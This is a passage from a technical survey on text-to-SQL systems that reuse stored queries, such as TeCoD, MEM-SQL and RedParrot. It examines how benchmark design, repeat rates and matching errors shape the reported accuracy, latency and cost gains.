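The White Plains log dates from 1978, and the bank and PayPal keep their records private. Researchers who want to measure how much a stored query helps have therefore had to create repeats from public benchmarks. Jivani and colleagues used two methods to create repeats for testing their system, TeCoD (Template Constrained Decoding). TeCoD's average gain on BIRD is more than twice as large with one method as with the other.

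### How TeCoD reuses a query

Suppose the wholesaler has stored the sales manager's question, "How much did customers in the North spend in March 2026?", along with SQL that an analyst has checked. TeCoD does the first two steps below in advance and the rest when a new question arrives.

1. Software turns the SQL into a template by blanking its constants, "North" and "2026-03".
2. A language model writes about ten more questions that fit the template, with new wording and new constants. Software blanks the constants in these as well, which gives entries such as "What did [string] customers buy from us in [string]?"
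3. The manager later asks, "What were our sales to the South in April 2026?" An embedding model turns this into a list of numbers, and TeCoD finds the stored wordings with the most similar lists. It picks the template of the closest one.
4. A second model, the matcher, compares the manager's question with each nearby wording of that template, and the majority result decides whether the template fits. If it doesn't, TeCoD writes the SQL in the ordinary way, usually with solved examples in the prompt. It doesn't try the second-closest template.
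5. If the template fits, software supplies the fixed SQL and the language model fills in only the blanks. At a number blank, it can write only characters that could form a number. Here it fills two text blanks, with "South" and "2026-04".

With in-context learning, the prompt includes a stored query, but the model can depart from it. Jivani and colleagues give an example from BIRD's database of Californian schools. The user asked how many schools in Los Angeles had more than 500 free meals but fewer than 700 free or reduced-price meals. The prompt included a solved question about Contra Costa that differed only in its constants, yet the model compared 700 with total enrollment instead of the meal count. TeCoD prevents this mistake because the column name is part of the fixed text.

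Keeping the text fixed also means that a wrong match almost always produces a wrong answer. "How many orders did the South place in April 2026?" sounds much like the sales question, but its SQL must count orders. If the matcher accepts the sales template, the query will add up amounts instead, whatever the language model writes in the blanks.

### Synthetic siblings and real repeats

For the synthetic design, Jivani and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's development questions into a matched half and an unmatched half. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to generate a sibling for each matched question, consisting of the same SQL with a different constant from the database and a differently worded question. They put the siblings in TeCoD's store and used the original human questions as the test set. The split produced 770 matched and 764 unmatched questions for BIRD, and 509 matched and 525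 unmatched for Spider.

The second design used only repeats already in the benchmarks. One question from each repeated template, along with paraphrases of it, went into the store, and the template's other questions became the test set. This left 73 matched questions in BIRD and 484 in Spider, where most were paraphrases.

In both designs, the template comes from a benchmark annotator's SQL, so TeCoD also reproduces the annotator's odd choices. One BIRD question asks how many home team goals the footballer Aaron Lennon scored. Its template adds up the home team's goals in matches where the player is listed ninth for the *away* team, which is unlikely to be what the question means. A model with a solved example in its prompt chose a home-team column instead, and the scorer marked it wrong. TeCoD would get credit for copying the template's odd join. A company might well want TeCoD to reproduce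 its own conventions this way, but TeCoD would also reproduce any mistakes that the analyst missed.

### Accuracy on matched questions

The table gives execution accuracy on BIRD's matched questions, with the synthetic design first and the real repeats second. "Template in prompt" means the model received the chosen template with an instruction to follow it, but nothing forced the model to do so. The last row is a plain average of the eight models.

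| Model | No examples | Three examples | Template in prompt | Template enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-1B | 40.9 / 63.0 | 50.7 / 68.5 | 54.6 / 64.4 | 86.9 / 83.6 |
| Granite-2B | 26.2 / 43.8 | 63.0 / 71.2 | 74.9 / 79.5 | 86.9 / 84.9 |
| Llama-8B | 44.8 / 61.6 | 73.9 / 83.6 | 84.2 / 87.7 | 89.2 / 89.0 |
| Granite-8B | 40.3 / 61.6 | 62.5 / 84.9 | 78.3 / 87.7 | 89.2 / 89.0 |
| CodeS-15B | 51.3 / 68.5 | 64.3 / 78.1 | 69.4 / 78.1 | 88.7 / 90.4 |
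| XiYanSQL-7B | 54.1 / 75.3 | 77.8 / 84.9 | 82.0 / 89.0 | 89.5 / 87.7 |
| XiYanSQL-14B | 55.7 / 74.0 | 79.9 / 89.0 | 90.4 / 93.2 | 88.1 / 90.4 |
| Arctic-7B | 63.3 / 79.5 | 69.2 / 79.5 | 75.3 / 83.6 | 86.4 / 89.0 |
| **Average** | **47.1 / 65.9** | **67.6 / 80.0** | **76.1 / 82.9** | **88.1 / 88.0** |

With an enforced template, the average is 88% in both designs. TeCoD adds about 20 points in the synthetic design but 8 on real repeats, because in-context learning reaches 80% on real repeats, compared with 68% in the synthetic design.

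For Granite-8B, an IBM model, the gain falls from 26.8 points to 4.1. On 73 questions, 4.1 points is three more correct answers, 65 instead of 62. Even if TeCoD corrected three answers and spoiled none, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.25, so the result could easily be chance. All eight models gained on the real repeats, but they answered the same 73 questions, so their results aren't independent.

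Jivani and colleagues call comparisons between the two designs "not meaningful" because the test questions are so different. Without any examples, the models average 66% on BIRD's real repeats and 47% on the synthetic design's matched questions, so the real repeats are easier. This fits the counts of SQL shapes, where simple queries matched one another more often.

Spider offers a rough check on whether the artificial siblings also contribute to the gap on BIRD. Nearly all of Spider's development questions have a repeat, so the two designs use questions of almost equal difficulty: the models average 79.7% and 80.1% without examples. TeCoD's average gains over in-context learning are also close, at 7.7 points in the synthetic design and 7.0 on real repeats. The gap on BIRD is therefore probably due more to which questions repeat than to o3-mini's writing. To judge which gain to expect, an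 office would need to know how hard its own repeated questions are, and no published log provides that.

Most of the remaining errors occur when the model fills in the blanks. Some constants are abbreviations or jargon that the model didn't find in the database. In one case, a question mentioned account 3 and a total of 3,539, and the model wrote 3539 in both blanks. In other cases, an apostrophe inside a text value kept the model from ending the value, so it continued the blank with more SQL.

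### Wrong matches

On BIRD's synthetic design, the matcher chose the right template for 92.2% of matched questions and rejected every template for 89.0% of unmatched ones. The figures for Spider were 97.6% and 86.9%. A simpler method, which accepts the nearest template if its similarity passes a threshold, scored 63.5% and 82.9% on BIRD.

The matcher needed a lot of training, for which Jivani and colleagues had o3-mini write 20 alternative wordings of each question in BIRD's training set. They also used similar-sounding questions with different templates as counterexamples. The trained matcher matched "What is Abomination's superpower?" to "Give me the super abilities that [blank] is known for." It wrongly rejected "Please list the leagues from Germany", although the store had a suitable template about a country's football league.

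Human wording could cause more trouble elsewhere. *NIFT-SQL* (2026), which trains a model to find the tables a question needs, reports that the model transferred poorly from synthetic questions to real logged ones. *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a system that converts each question into a standard description and reuses a stored result if the descriptions match. The system was only 51% accurate on BIRD's human-written questions. A confidence threshold raised precision to 77%, but the system then covered only 37% of questions.

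The matcher's errors are enough to explain the 3 to 7 points that TeCoD loses on unmatched questions. The matcher wrongly accepts a template for about 11% of BIRD's unmatched questions, and the models would otherwise have answered about half of those correctly, so these errors lower accuracy by about 5.5 points.

The same calculation suggests that better models would lose more. A model that answers 80% of new questions correctly would lose about 8.8 points with the same matcher, because it would have correctly answered more of the questions that the matcher wrongly diverts. It would also gain less on matched questions.

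### The share of questions that must match

With $m$ again as the share of matched questions, let $g$ be the gain on them and $\ell$ the loss on unmatched ones. TeCoD raises overall accuracy if $m\,g$ is greater than $(1-m)\,\ell$, which means

$$m > \frac{\ell}{g+\ell}$$

The table applies this to BIRD with losses of 3 and 7 points.

| Model | Synthetic gain | Break-even share | Gain on real repeats | Break-even share |
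|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-8B | 26.8 points | 10–21% | 4.1 points | 42–63% |
| Average of eight models | 20.5 points | 13–25% | 8.0 points | 27–47% |
| XiYanSQL-14B | 8.2 points | 27–46% | 1.4 points | 69–84% |

The break-even shares for real repeats are less certain. Jivani and colleagues don't report a separate loss for that design, so the calculation uses the same range for both designs. They also matched the real repeats with a larger model (4 billion parameters), which may have made fewer false matches.

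At the bank, between 43% and 59% of questions match an earlier one. If the synthetic gains apply there, TeCoD helps on average, and Granite-8B gains about 11 points, assuming a 50% match rate and a 5-point loss. If the real-repeat gains apply, Granite-8B loses about half a point. The bank's repetition alone is therefore not enough to justify using TeCoD with a particular model.

BIRD has far too little repetition for TeCoD to help. If Granite-8B answered the development questions one at a time and stored each checked query, about 5% would match. Even if accuracy on those questions rose by 26.8 points, as it did in the synthetic test, a 5-point loss on the rest would lower the overall score by about 3.5 points. A developer who relied on that result would reject a system that could help at the bank.

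### Why a 50:50 test is an assumption about frequency

The synthetic design has almost equal numbers of matched and unmatched questions, so $m$ is about 50% in its overall average. In the tests with real repeats, $m$ is 54% for BIRD (73 matched and 61 unmatched questions) and 97% for Spider (484 matched and 15 unmatched). All of these shares were chosen or inherited when the tests were built.

Using matched questions for half the test is reasonable given the bank's record, but a different share can change which design looks best. Before any training, one version of the matcher recognized 30.9% of BIRD's matched questions and rejected 95.3% of the unmatched ones. In a 50:50 test, it is right on about 63% of questions, compared with 91% for the trained matcher. At BIRD's natural match rate of 5%, however, the untrained matcher would be right on 92.1% of questions and the trained one on 89.2%.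 The two tie when about 9% of questions match.

In the matched half, each test question has its own sibling in the store, so the design gives no extra weight to popular templates. At the wholesaler, questions about regional sales would make up half of the total, and TeCoD's accuracy there would depend heavily on whether it recognized that one template. A test with one question per sibling can't reproduce this, even if its overall share of matched questions is right.

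### Enforcement matters less for stronger models

XiYanSQL-14B, the largest of the newer SQL models in these tests, did slightly better when the template was only in its prompt than when it was enforced. It scored 90.4% versus 88.1% in the synthetic design, and 93.2% versus 90.4% on real repeats, a difference of two questions. Jivani and colleagues suggest that a capable model can follow a template without being forced to and may also recover when the matcher picks the wrong one.

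All eight models are small by current standards. In *MEM-SQL*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) report results for much newer ones, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Their benchmark, HARE, has 1,600 requests based on 823 checked queries from Spider, BIRD and two benchmarks of company data, Spider 2.0 and BEAVER. A language model wrote the requests, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed and repaired them, so HARE is also synthetic.

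HARE scores different kinds of reuse separately. Its 143 "parametric changes" are the closest to TeCoD's matched questions because they keep the structure of an old query but change a name, date or cut-off. They also include a few changes that strict templates don't allow, such as reversing the sort order. The table compares four ways of answering them. The two middle columns use DAIL-SQL, which puts up to nine solved examples in the prompt. The last column is the researchers' own system, MEM-SQL, which supplies templates, reusable pieces of SQL and notes on what columns mean, but doesn't enforce them.

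| Model | No history | Examples, schema always given | Examples, schema only if needed | MEM-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46.9% | 92.3% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 29.4% | 70.6% | 70.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26.6% | 42.0% | 57.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 36.4% | 59.4% | 76.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 26.6% | 42.7% | 69.9% | 68.5% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 23.1% | 30.1% | 67.8% | 70.6% |

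Gemini 4 Argon does about as well when given old queries as ordinary solved examples as it does with MEM-SQL. Without old queries, it gets fewer than half of these requests right. Some of the improvement from old queries may reflect the scoring, which requires the columns in a fixed order, because an old query shows the expected layout. Still, even a frontier model benefits greatly from past queries when a question repeats.

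For the weaker models, MEM-SQL is far more accurate than solved examples only when the schema is in the prompt. Without it, Granite's accuracy with examples rises from 30.1% to 67.8%, close to MEM-SQL's 70.6%. The full schema apparently makes it harder for the smaller models to adapt an example. Wang, Pei and colleagues also tested A-MEM, which stores solved questions as linked notes. When the schema was withheld until needed, A-MEM beat MEM-SQL on three models, tied on one and lost on two. Much of the apparent advantage of templates therefore comes from when the system reads the schema.

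The benefit nearly disappears when a request needs a new query structure. On HARE's 285 "structural changes", Gemini 4 Argon scores 13.3% without history and 16.1% with MEM-SQL. MEM-SQL would add about 25 points on a workload split equally between parametric and structural changes, but only about 5 points if 5% of the changes were parametric. HARE's published overall gain for this model, from 45.1% to 57.5%, therefore depends on the proportions chosen for the benchmark.

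### Systems tested on both old and new questions

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *From Test-Time Scaling to Reusable Memory*, separated recurring questions from new ones on BIRD. They had Qwen3.5-27B answer 70% of the development questions, gave it up to three more attempts at those it got wrong, and stored the queries it corrected. Later, the model could see five stored queries from the same database before it answered.

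| What the model answers | Without the store | With the store |
|---|---|---|
| A question whose corrected query is in the store | 1.8% | 96.1% |
| The same question, with its own query removed | 1.8% | 56.0% |
| A new question about the same database | 62.0% | 66.4% |

The jump from 1.8% to 96.1% overstates the benefit of repetition, because the store contains only questions that the model first got wrong. It holds about 126 queries from 1,073 questions. If all 1,073 questions were repeated once and the store didn't affect the others, accuracy would rise by about 11 points, which is still more than the 4.3-point gain on new questions. The repeats also keep the same wording and constants, so they don't test whether the model can adapt a query to a different constant, such as another month.

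Unlike TeCoD, this method also helps with new questions. Across three runs, it corrected 127 wrong answers to new questions and made 67 correct ones wrong. The stored queries are suggestions, so the model can ignore an unsuitable one. Average accuracy rises on both new and recurring questions, so the method improves average accuracy whatever share of questions recur, though that share affects the size of the gain.

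Much of the gain on new questions seems to come from showing the model how the database works. When Wang, Qi and colleagues shuffled the stored SQL so that each question was paired with the wrong query, 73% of the gain remained. The names, values and joins in the queries were still useful. But when the model stored the most common answer among its own attempts without checking it, accuracy on new questions was 2 points lower than with no store.

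Wang, Qi and colleagues chose not to combine their results into a single estimate of value, because that would require knowing how often queries recur in a particular workload. BIRD can't provide that rate, and fewer than 1% of their new questions had a stored query with the same template.

*TailorSQL* (2025) takes a looser approach to reuse. It extracts joins, filters and groupings from old queries and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. The evaluation used half of each benchmark's questions as a query log and the other half as a test. With a random split, TailorSQL beat a generic system by 11 to 23 points on three benchmarks. One was BIRD, whose questions rarely share a whole template, so most of the gain there must come from reusing parts of queries. A query log can therefore help even when few questions match a whole template.

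When the test questions used entirely different tables from the log, the generic system did better. TailorSQL therefore switches between the two systems based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a simulation where the questions changed from familiar to unfamiliar halfway through, accuracy dropped briefly and then recovered as ratings came in. The experiments used Claude 3 Haiku, an old and fairly weak model, so current models may not show gains of the same size.

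Other tests of query history leave out repeats. *BIRD-History* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats BIRD's development queries as a log and adds 1,393 new tasks, which a language model wrote and people checked. The instructions called for new logic built from pieces of old queries. On average, the new queries are 3.4 times as long as BIRD's and reuse about five pieces each. This is a demanding test of whether a system can find knowledge in a log, but an office worker asking for last month's figure again wouldn't need a new query built from old pieces.

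Having a real query log doesn't guarantee a realistic test either. In *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL*, Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi (2026) built a system that uses about 500,000 past queries from an Amazon analytics database to work out what 240 poorly documented tables contain and how they join. They tested it at Amazon on 35 questions, 25 of which a language model wrote to cover different combinations of tables. Two data engineers preferred the new system's SQL in 70% of cases and a simpler system's in 10%. They could have used the log to measure how often each kind of query recurs, but the test weights all 35 questions equally and doesn't score recurring ones separately.

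## Response time and cost when questions repeat

A stored query can save a user time as well as prevent a wrong answer. The time saved across a workload depends on how often questions match stored ones.

### Writing the SQL and running it

A user waits mainly for the model to generate SQL and for the database to run it. Generation probably takes longer for most questions. On Amazon Redshift, 87% of statements finish within a second, while Jivani and colleagues report 6.9 seconds per question for XiYanSQL-7B and 9.7 for XiYanSQL-14B. But about 1% of Redshift's statements run for more than a minute, and saving a few seconds of generation hardly matters for those. When a question repeats, reusing the earlier result would remove nearly the whole wait, but that result may be out of date.

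BIRD's Valid Efficiency Score measures efficiency only by running time. Wrong queries score zero, so the score largely follows accuracy. Human experts scored 90.27 on the hidden test, close to their accuracy of 92.96%, and the best system on the efficiency leaderboard reached 80.40.

In August 2024 the BIRD team stopped using its original efficiency score for new submissions because the ratio of running times had no upper limit. Suppose a model writes ten correct queries, of which nine take twice as long as their gold queries and one takes a hundredth as long. Dividing the gold query's time by the model's gives 0.5 nine times and 100 once. The average is 10.45, which suggests the model's queries are very fast, although nine of the ten are slower than their gold queries.

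Even with a cap on the ratio, two systems that write identical SQL would get the same score if one took a second to write it and the other took thirty. Malekpour (2025) notes in *Enhancing Text-to-SQL Systems Through LLM Routing and Effective Evaluation* that BIRD ranks submissions on accuracy alone, so developers have little reason to avoid slow models.

### TeCoD's timings

Forcing a model to follow a template can slow it down, because ordinary enforcement software checks which fragments of text the template allows before the model writes each one, even when only one is possible. TeCoD avoids this by having the model write only the constants. This table gives the time per question relative to the same model writing SQL freely, so a figure below 1 means it was faster.

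| Model | BIRD, TeCoD | BIRD, ordinary enforcement | Spider, TeCoD | Spider, ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeS-1B | 1.15 | 2.66 | 0.32 | 2.30 |
| Granite-2B | 0.62 | 1.44 | 0.16 | 1.22 |
| Llama-8B | 1.24 | 2.74 | 0.43 | 2.83 |
| CodeS-15B | 0.87 | 1.34 | 0.29 | 1.28 |

Jivani and colleagues report 2.2 times lower latency overall on matched questions, but they don't say which models or benchmarks that figure covers. On average, TeCoD takes 0.97 times as long as generating SQL without a template on BIRD, and 0.30 times as long on Spider. The difference may come from the constants the model has to fill in. For example, a Spider query that counts all singers has none, so the model has almost nothing to write.

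The paper's conclusion reports a speedup of 1.5 to 2.2 times. This is very close to TeCoD's advantage over ordinary enforcement on BIRD, so part of the claimed gain may be measured against ordinary enforcement rather than a model generating SQL without enforcement.

The times in the table probably leave out the search for a matching template, which a user would also have to wait for in practice. The timing test used all 1,534 BIRD questions and all 1,034 Spider questions, including those with no match in the accuracy tests, so the researchers apparently gave the model the right template each time.

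Arctic-7B, a reasoning model that writes out its reasoning before the SQL, has the largest saving in seconds. Its average response time falls from 20 seconds to 6. The 6-second average must cover only matched questions, because half the test questions are unmatched and still take 20 seconds, which keeps the overall average from falling below 10.

### The mean wait

Let $h$ be the hit rate, the share of questions that a system answers from its store. If a hit takes $T_{\text{hit}}$ on average and a miss takes $T_{\text{miss}}$, the mean wait is

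$$\bar{T} = h\,T_{\text{hit}} + (1-h)\,T_{\text{miss}}$$

With Arctic-7B's times and perfect matching, the mean response time would be 19.3 seconds at BIRD's natural match rate of about 5%. At the bank, where 43% to 59% of questions match an earlier one, it would be 14.0 to 11.7 seconds.

If a hit is $k$ times as fast as a miss, the whole workload speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{T_{\text{miss}}}{\bar{T}} = \frac{1}{1-h+h/k}$$

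Even if hits took no time, the speedup couldn't exceed $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the hit rate. A store that handles half of all questions can therefore at most halve the mean wait.

*KGCache* (2026) illustrates this limit. It stores facts retrieved from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and reuses them for similar questions. Hits were up to 17.98 times as fast as misses, but the overall speed-up was at most 1.08 because its two benchmarks contain little repetition. No question repeats exactly, and matching by meaning produced hits on at most 8.2% of questions. Putting 8.2% and 17.98 into the formula gives 1.08.

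The formula assumes that a miss takes equally long whatever the hit rate, which isn't true on a busy server. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) sent 2,000 chatbot requests to a model running on one graphics processor. Their cache answered 483 of them, so under the formula the mean wait could fall by at most 24%. At the highest load it fell by 32%, because the remaining requests spent less time in the queue.

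### Why P90 can stay high

Companies often report P90, the time within which 90% of requests finish, because an average can hide long waits. Repeated questions affect P90 very differently from the mean.

Suppose every hit is faster than every miss. If more than 10% of requests miss, the slowest 10% are all misses, and so is the request at the 90% mark. P90 then equals the time within which this share of the misses finish:

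$$q = \frac{0.9-h}{1-h}$$

With no hits, the overall P90 is the 90th percentile of the slow requests ($q$ = 90%). With a hit rate of 50%, it is their 80th percentile ($q$ = 80%), which is only slightly lower in the ranking. P90 falls among the fast requests only when the hit rate passes 90%.

In this invented example, hits take between 1 and 3 seconds and misses between 10 and 30, spread evenly in both cases.

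| Hit rate | Mean wait | P90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.0 s | 28.0 s |
| 5% | 19.1 s | 27.9 s |
| 50% | 11.0 s | 26.0 s |
| 80% | 5.6 s | 20.0 s |
| 89% | 4.0 s | 11.8 s |
| 95% | 2.9 s | 2.9 s |
| 100% | 2.0 s | 2.8 s |

At a hit rate of 50%, the mean has dropped by 45% but P90 by only 7%. A developer who tests this system only on questions with a match would report a P90 of 2.8 seconds, while a company like the bank would measure about 26 seconds. At PayPal's reported hit rate of 35–40%, many users would get a quick answer, but P90 would still fall among the misses.

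### RedParrot at Xiaohongshu

*RedParrot* describes a system for business questions at the social platform Xiaohongshu. The system writes queries in a restricted language instead of SQL. For "What is Apple's 2025 sales volume?", the query specifies one table, the figure to add up and a filter on the year. Other software can then turn the query into SQL. The company joins its data into wide tables beforehand, so the model doesn't have to write joins. The results therefore don't transfer directly to Text-to-SQL.

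The company's original pipeline calls language models several times to interpret the question, find the data and write each part of the query. *RedParrot* reports that it has a P90 response time of 30.25 seconds and uses about 26,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The 30.25 seconds is the sum of the P90s for five steps, which usually overstates the P90 of the whole pipeline because a request that is slow at one step may be quick at the next. The main version of the pipeline, timed as a whole, had a P90 of 22 to 34 seconds, depending on the test set.

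RedParrot avoids most of these steps by keeping a store of question skeletons, which are questions without their names, dates and other details. "Apple 25 sales" and "Huawei's sales from 23 to 25" have the same skeleton. The system groups the skeletons of past questions and stores representative ones with their queries. For a new question, an embedding model trained to ignore names finds the closest skeletons. The system looks up any company terms and database values it needs, and a language model adapts the stored query in one call. If no stored skeleton is close enough, the production system falls back on the original pipeline.

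The researchers prepared two versions of a test set for each of three business areas. The table compares the main version of the pipeline to RedParrot without the fallback.

| Test set | Questions | Accuracy, pipeline | Accuracy, RedParrot | P90, pipeline | P90, RedParrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce-095 | 445 | 45.6% | 48.7% | 22.0 s | 7.2 s |
| Commerce-0916 | 373 | 45.8% | 57.6% | 25.0 s | 7.2 s |
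| Community-095 | 66 | 59.1% | 66.7% | 26.0 s | 7.8 s |
| Community-0916 | 61 | 60.7% | 59.0% | 34.0 s | 7.7 s |
| Trading-095 | 31 | 22.6% | 38.7% | 24.0 s | 7.8 s |
| Trading-0916 | 24 | 20.8% | 33.3% | 29.0 s | 9.2 s |

*RedParrot* reports an average speed-up of 3.6 times, but the times in its table give 3.4. It lists the same speed-ups for the commerce sets as for the community sets, and these don't match the commerce times. The average accuracy gain of about 8 points gives each test set equal weight, although 818 of the 1,000 questions are from the commerce sets. Weighting by the number of questions lowers the gain to about 7 points. On Trading-0916, a gain of 12.5 points means three more correct answers.

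These test sets almost certainly consist mainly of questions that the store covers. *RedParrot* doesn't say so explicitly, but it calls some of the datasets "covered". On the latest set for each area, the search found at least one relevant skeleton among its top five for 93.6% of commerce questions and for every community and trading question, so the store lacked a suitable skeleton for at most 6.4% of the questions in any area. The P90s of 7 to 9 seconds are therefore close to what users would experience if nearly every question matched a stored skeleton.

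With the fallback switched on, RedParrot's average P90 response time is 25.5 seconds, only slightly below the pipeline's own average of 26.7 seconds across the six test sets. P90 stays near the pipeline's level when more than about 10% of requests take the slow route, so it doesn't show how much RedParrot shortens the mean wait, if at all. If half the questions matched, the mean would fall considerably with almost the same P90, but it would barely change if only a few matched. The paper reports neither the mean nor the share of requests that fell back.

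Another table in the paper lists "coverage" of 12% to 22% for the store, without defining the term. If coverage means the share of incoming questions that the store can answer, more than three quarters of requests would take the slow route. That would be consistent with the P90, but it would also mean that the company's questions repeat less than *RedParrot* suggests.

### Spider and BIRD with added near-duplicates

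The researchers also tested RedParrot on versions of Spider and BIRD in its own query language. Like Jivani and colleagues, they found that the original benchmarks had too few similar questions to represent a company's question history, so they put the original questions in the store and had a language model write variations as the test set. Some variations change only the wording, some change a filter's value, and the hardest replace both the filter's column and its value.

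RedParrot scored 77.8% on the 769 Spider variations, compared with 47.9% for a model without the store. On the 1,001 BIRD variations, it scored 65.5%, compared with 25.8%. Because the researchers built every test question from a stored one, these gains of about 30 and 40 points are for a workload in which every question has a match in the store. If only half the questions had a match, the gain would be about half as large, provided the store didn't lower scores on the others.

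The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of skeletons, because the baseline couldn't use the similar old queries. TeCoD's tests showed that ordinary solved examples can provide much of that benefit. On Spider, RedParrot's accuracy ranged from 87.3% for reworded questions to 71.3% for those with a new column and value, so accuracy depends on the kind of repetition as well as the amount.

### Hit rates and wrong matches

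A semantic cache, which reuses an old answer when a new question has a similar meaning, can raise its hit rate by accepting looser matches. Published hit rates therefore mean little without an error rate.

Cui and colleagues set limits on the share of all requests that could receive a wrong cached answer. On 120,000 real web searches, their cache answered 3.8% of requests with a limit of 0.5%, 6.9% with a limit of 1%, and 11.9% with a limit of 2%. A simpler cache with a fixed similarity threshold answered 23.2%, but in at least one test run it exceeded the 2% limit, which means that more than 8.6% of the requests it answered got a wrong answer. About 30% of the searches had no equivalent anywhere in the stream, so no cache could have answered them correctly.

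Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a stored answer fits a new question. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) give the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription", which look alike but need different answers. In their benchmarks, a cache with a loose similarity threshold gave wrong answers to 11–34% of all requests. They warn that these rates are overstated, because a human check found that the benchmarks label some acceptable matches as errors.

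Checking a match before using it can help if the checker is accurate. In tests by Xin and Abouelseoud, a perfect checker would have raised the hit rate by 20 to 28 points without increasing errors. A small ready-made model raised it by only 1 to 3 points on chatbot requests and did worse than no checker on web searches. Training the model on examples from each dataset improved the results, as it did for TeCoD's matcher. But on customer-support messages spanning several years, the mix of requests changed and the training began to make the results worse.

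The reliability of a match also depends on how much the workload repeats. With the rates for TeCoD's matcher on BIRD (92.2% correct matches, 11.0% false ones) and $m$ again as the share of matched questions, the share of accepted templates that are wrong is at least

$$\frac{0.110\,(1-m)}{0.922\,m + 0.110\,(1-m)}$$

When half the questions match, about 11% of the fast route's answers would use the wrong template. The share is between 8% and 14% at the bank's match rates, but 69% at BIRD's natural rate of 5%. At that 5% rate, the system would answer about 15% of questions by the fast route, and counting them all as hits would make the cache look three times as useful as it is. A user who noticed a wrong answer would also have to ask again and wait for the slow route.

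The cache in Bindschaedler's *Semantic Caching for OLAP via LLM-Based Query Canonicalization* requires the questions' standard descriptions to match exactly instead of using similarity scores. This loses some cache hits, but the cache can make up for some of them by deriving new results from stored ones, for example by adding up monthly sales to get a quarterly total.

### Savings in a deployed system

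*Semantic Caching and Intent-Driven Context Optimization* (Singh, 2026) reports on a company's own product, which answers inventory questions by writing Python code instead of SQL. The product received 10,247 questions from 127 users over three months. If it classifies a new question as equivalent to an earlier one, it returns the earlier answer. If the questions are only similar, it uses the earlier plan as a guide.

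| How the system answered | Share of questions | Accuracy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned an old answer | 23.1% | 98.7% | 2.1 s |
| Adapted an old plan | 44.2% | 95.2% | 9.4 s |
| Started afresh | 32.7% | 91.4% | 16.4 s |

Singh gives an overall average of 8.2 seconds, but the average calculated from the three rows is 10.0. Even 10.0 would be a worthwhile improvement on 16.4. But if the fresh answers are consistently the slowest, the P90 response time would still be that of a fresh answer, because fresh answers make up almost a third of the total.

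The combined hit rate of 67% doesn't measure how often templates repeat, because the system reuses an old plan whenever its similarity score is at least 0.50, which could include fairly different questions. The company also filled the cache with 1,021 prepared questions before launch. The higher accuracy of cached answers may partly reflect easier questions, although accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.8% when Singh removed the cache.

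The average model cost was $0.0089 per question, or about $91 for all three months. The time saved is more valuable. If every question had taken 16.4 seconds, users would have waited about 18 hours longer in total than the wait calculated from the table. A company that pays more per question can also use the mean-wait formula for cost by replacing the times for a hit and a miss with their prices. The calculation should include the cost of having someone check the stored queries.

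### Routing questions by difficulty

A system can also save money on questions it has never seen by sending easy ones to a cheaper model. In *EllieSQL*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose among three ways of writing SQL, from a single direct attempt to a long process with worked examples. On BIRD's development set, this used over 40% fewer tokens than always using the most elaborate method, with no loss of accuracy.

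Malekpour found smaller savings when choosing among GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model. GPT-4o alone scored 61.0% on BIRD's development set. The most cautious router cut costs by a factor of 1.1 and scored 60.1%, while the cheapest cut them by a factor of 1.4 but scored only 55.2%. The routers sent most questions to GPT-4o because they predicted that no model would answer them correctly. These models are old, so the trade-off may have changed.

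Routing also adds time, 0.47 or 1.16 seconds per question with Malekpour's routers. This delay matters little before a 20-second reasoning process, but even the faster router would add more than half to the 0.84 seconds that LuthorSQL's small model needs.

Routing saves more when a cheap model can handle a larger share of the questions. That share may be higher or lower for the wholesaler's staff than on BIRD, so an office like the wholesaler's can't use BIRD's mix of questions to predict its savings.

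## Test sets weighted by real use or drawn from it

The wholesaler would learn more from a benchmark result if the test questions resembled those its staff ask. Researchers have tried to achieve this by changing the mix of questions in existing benchmarks, taking SQL from a company's logs, and labelling questions that people typed into a live system. Most of them also removed repeated queries, to save work or to make the test more varied, and so lost the information about how often each query occurred.

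### Matching the mix of query types

*A Demonstration of SQLyzr* describes a testing platform with 20,979 questions and gold queries from Spider, BIRD and the company benchmark BEAVER. The platform sorts queries by their SQL structure into six categories and 36 subcategories, from simple to complex. The platform includes a subset of questions in which each category has the same share as in SQLShare, a log of SQL that scientists wrote for themselves. A company can also match the test to its own query log.

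The paper gives no scores from before and after the matching. *SQLyzr* (Abedini, 2026), the thesis behind the platform, compares two systems with similar overall accuracy and reports that the platform showed their relative strengths and weaknesses more clearly. If two systems are good at different categories, a new mix of categories could change which one leads. How much the scores change depends on how much each system's accuracy varies by category and how far the new mix differs from the old one.

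Nested queries make up about 15% of Spider's distinct queries, while *Facilitating SQL Query Composition and Analysis* (2020) reports 7.88% for SQLShare and 0.34% for the sky survey's log. The last column below uses these shares to calculate the overall accuracy of a hypothetical system that gets 60% of nested queries right and 90% of all others.

| Source of the mix | Nested queries | Score of the invented system |
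|---|---|---|
| Spider | 14.8% | 85.6% |
| SQLShare | 7.9% | 87.6% |
| Sky survey | 0.3% | 89.9% |

Matching Spider to SQLShare would raise this system's score by 2 points, and matching it to the sky survey would raise it by 4. Both logs record scientists' work, so the choice of log can matter as much as the decision to reweight. (The sources may also define nesting a little differently.)

Even with the right log, accuracy within a category can differ between the benchmark and the company. Let $q_c$ be the share of users' questions in category $c$, $A_c$ the system's accuracy on those questions, and $\bar{a}_c$ its accuracy on the benchmark's questions in the same category. The matched score is the sum of $q_c\,\bar{a}_c$, and it misses the accuracy users get by

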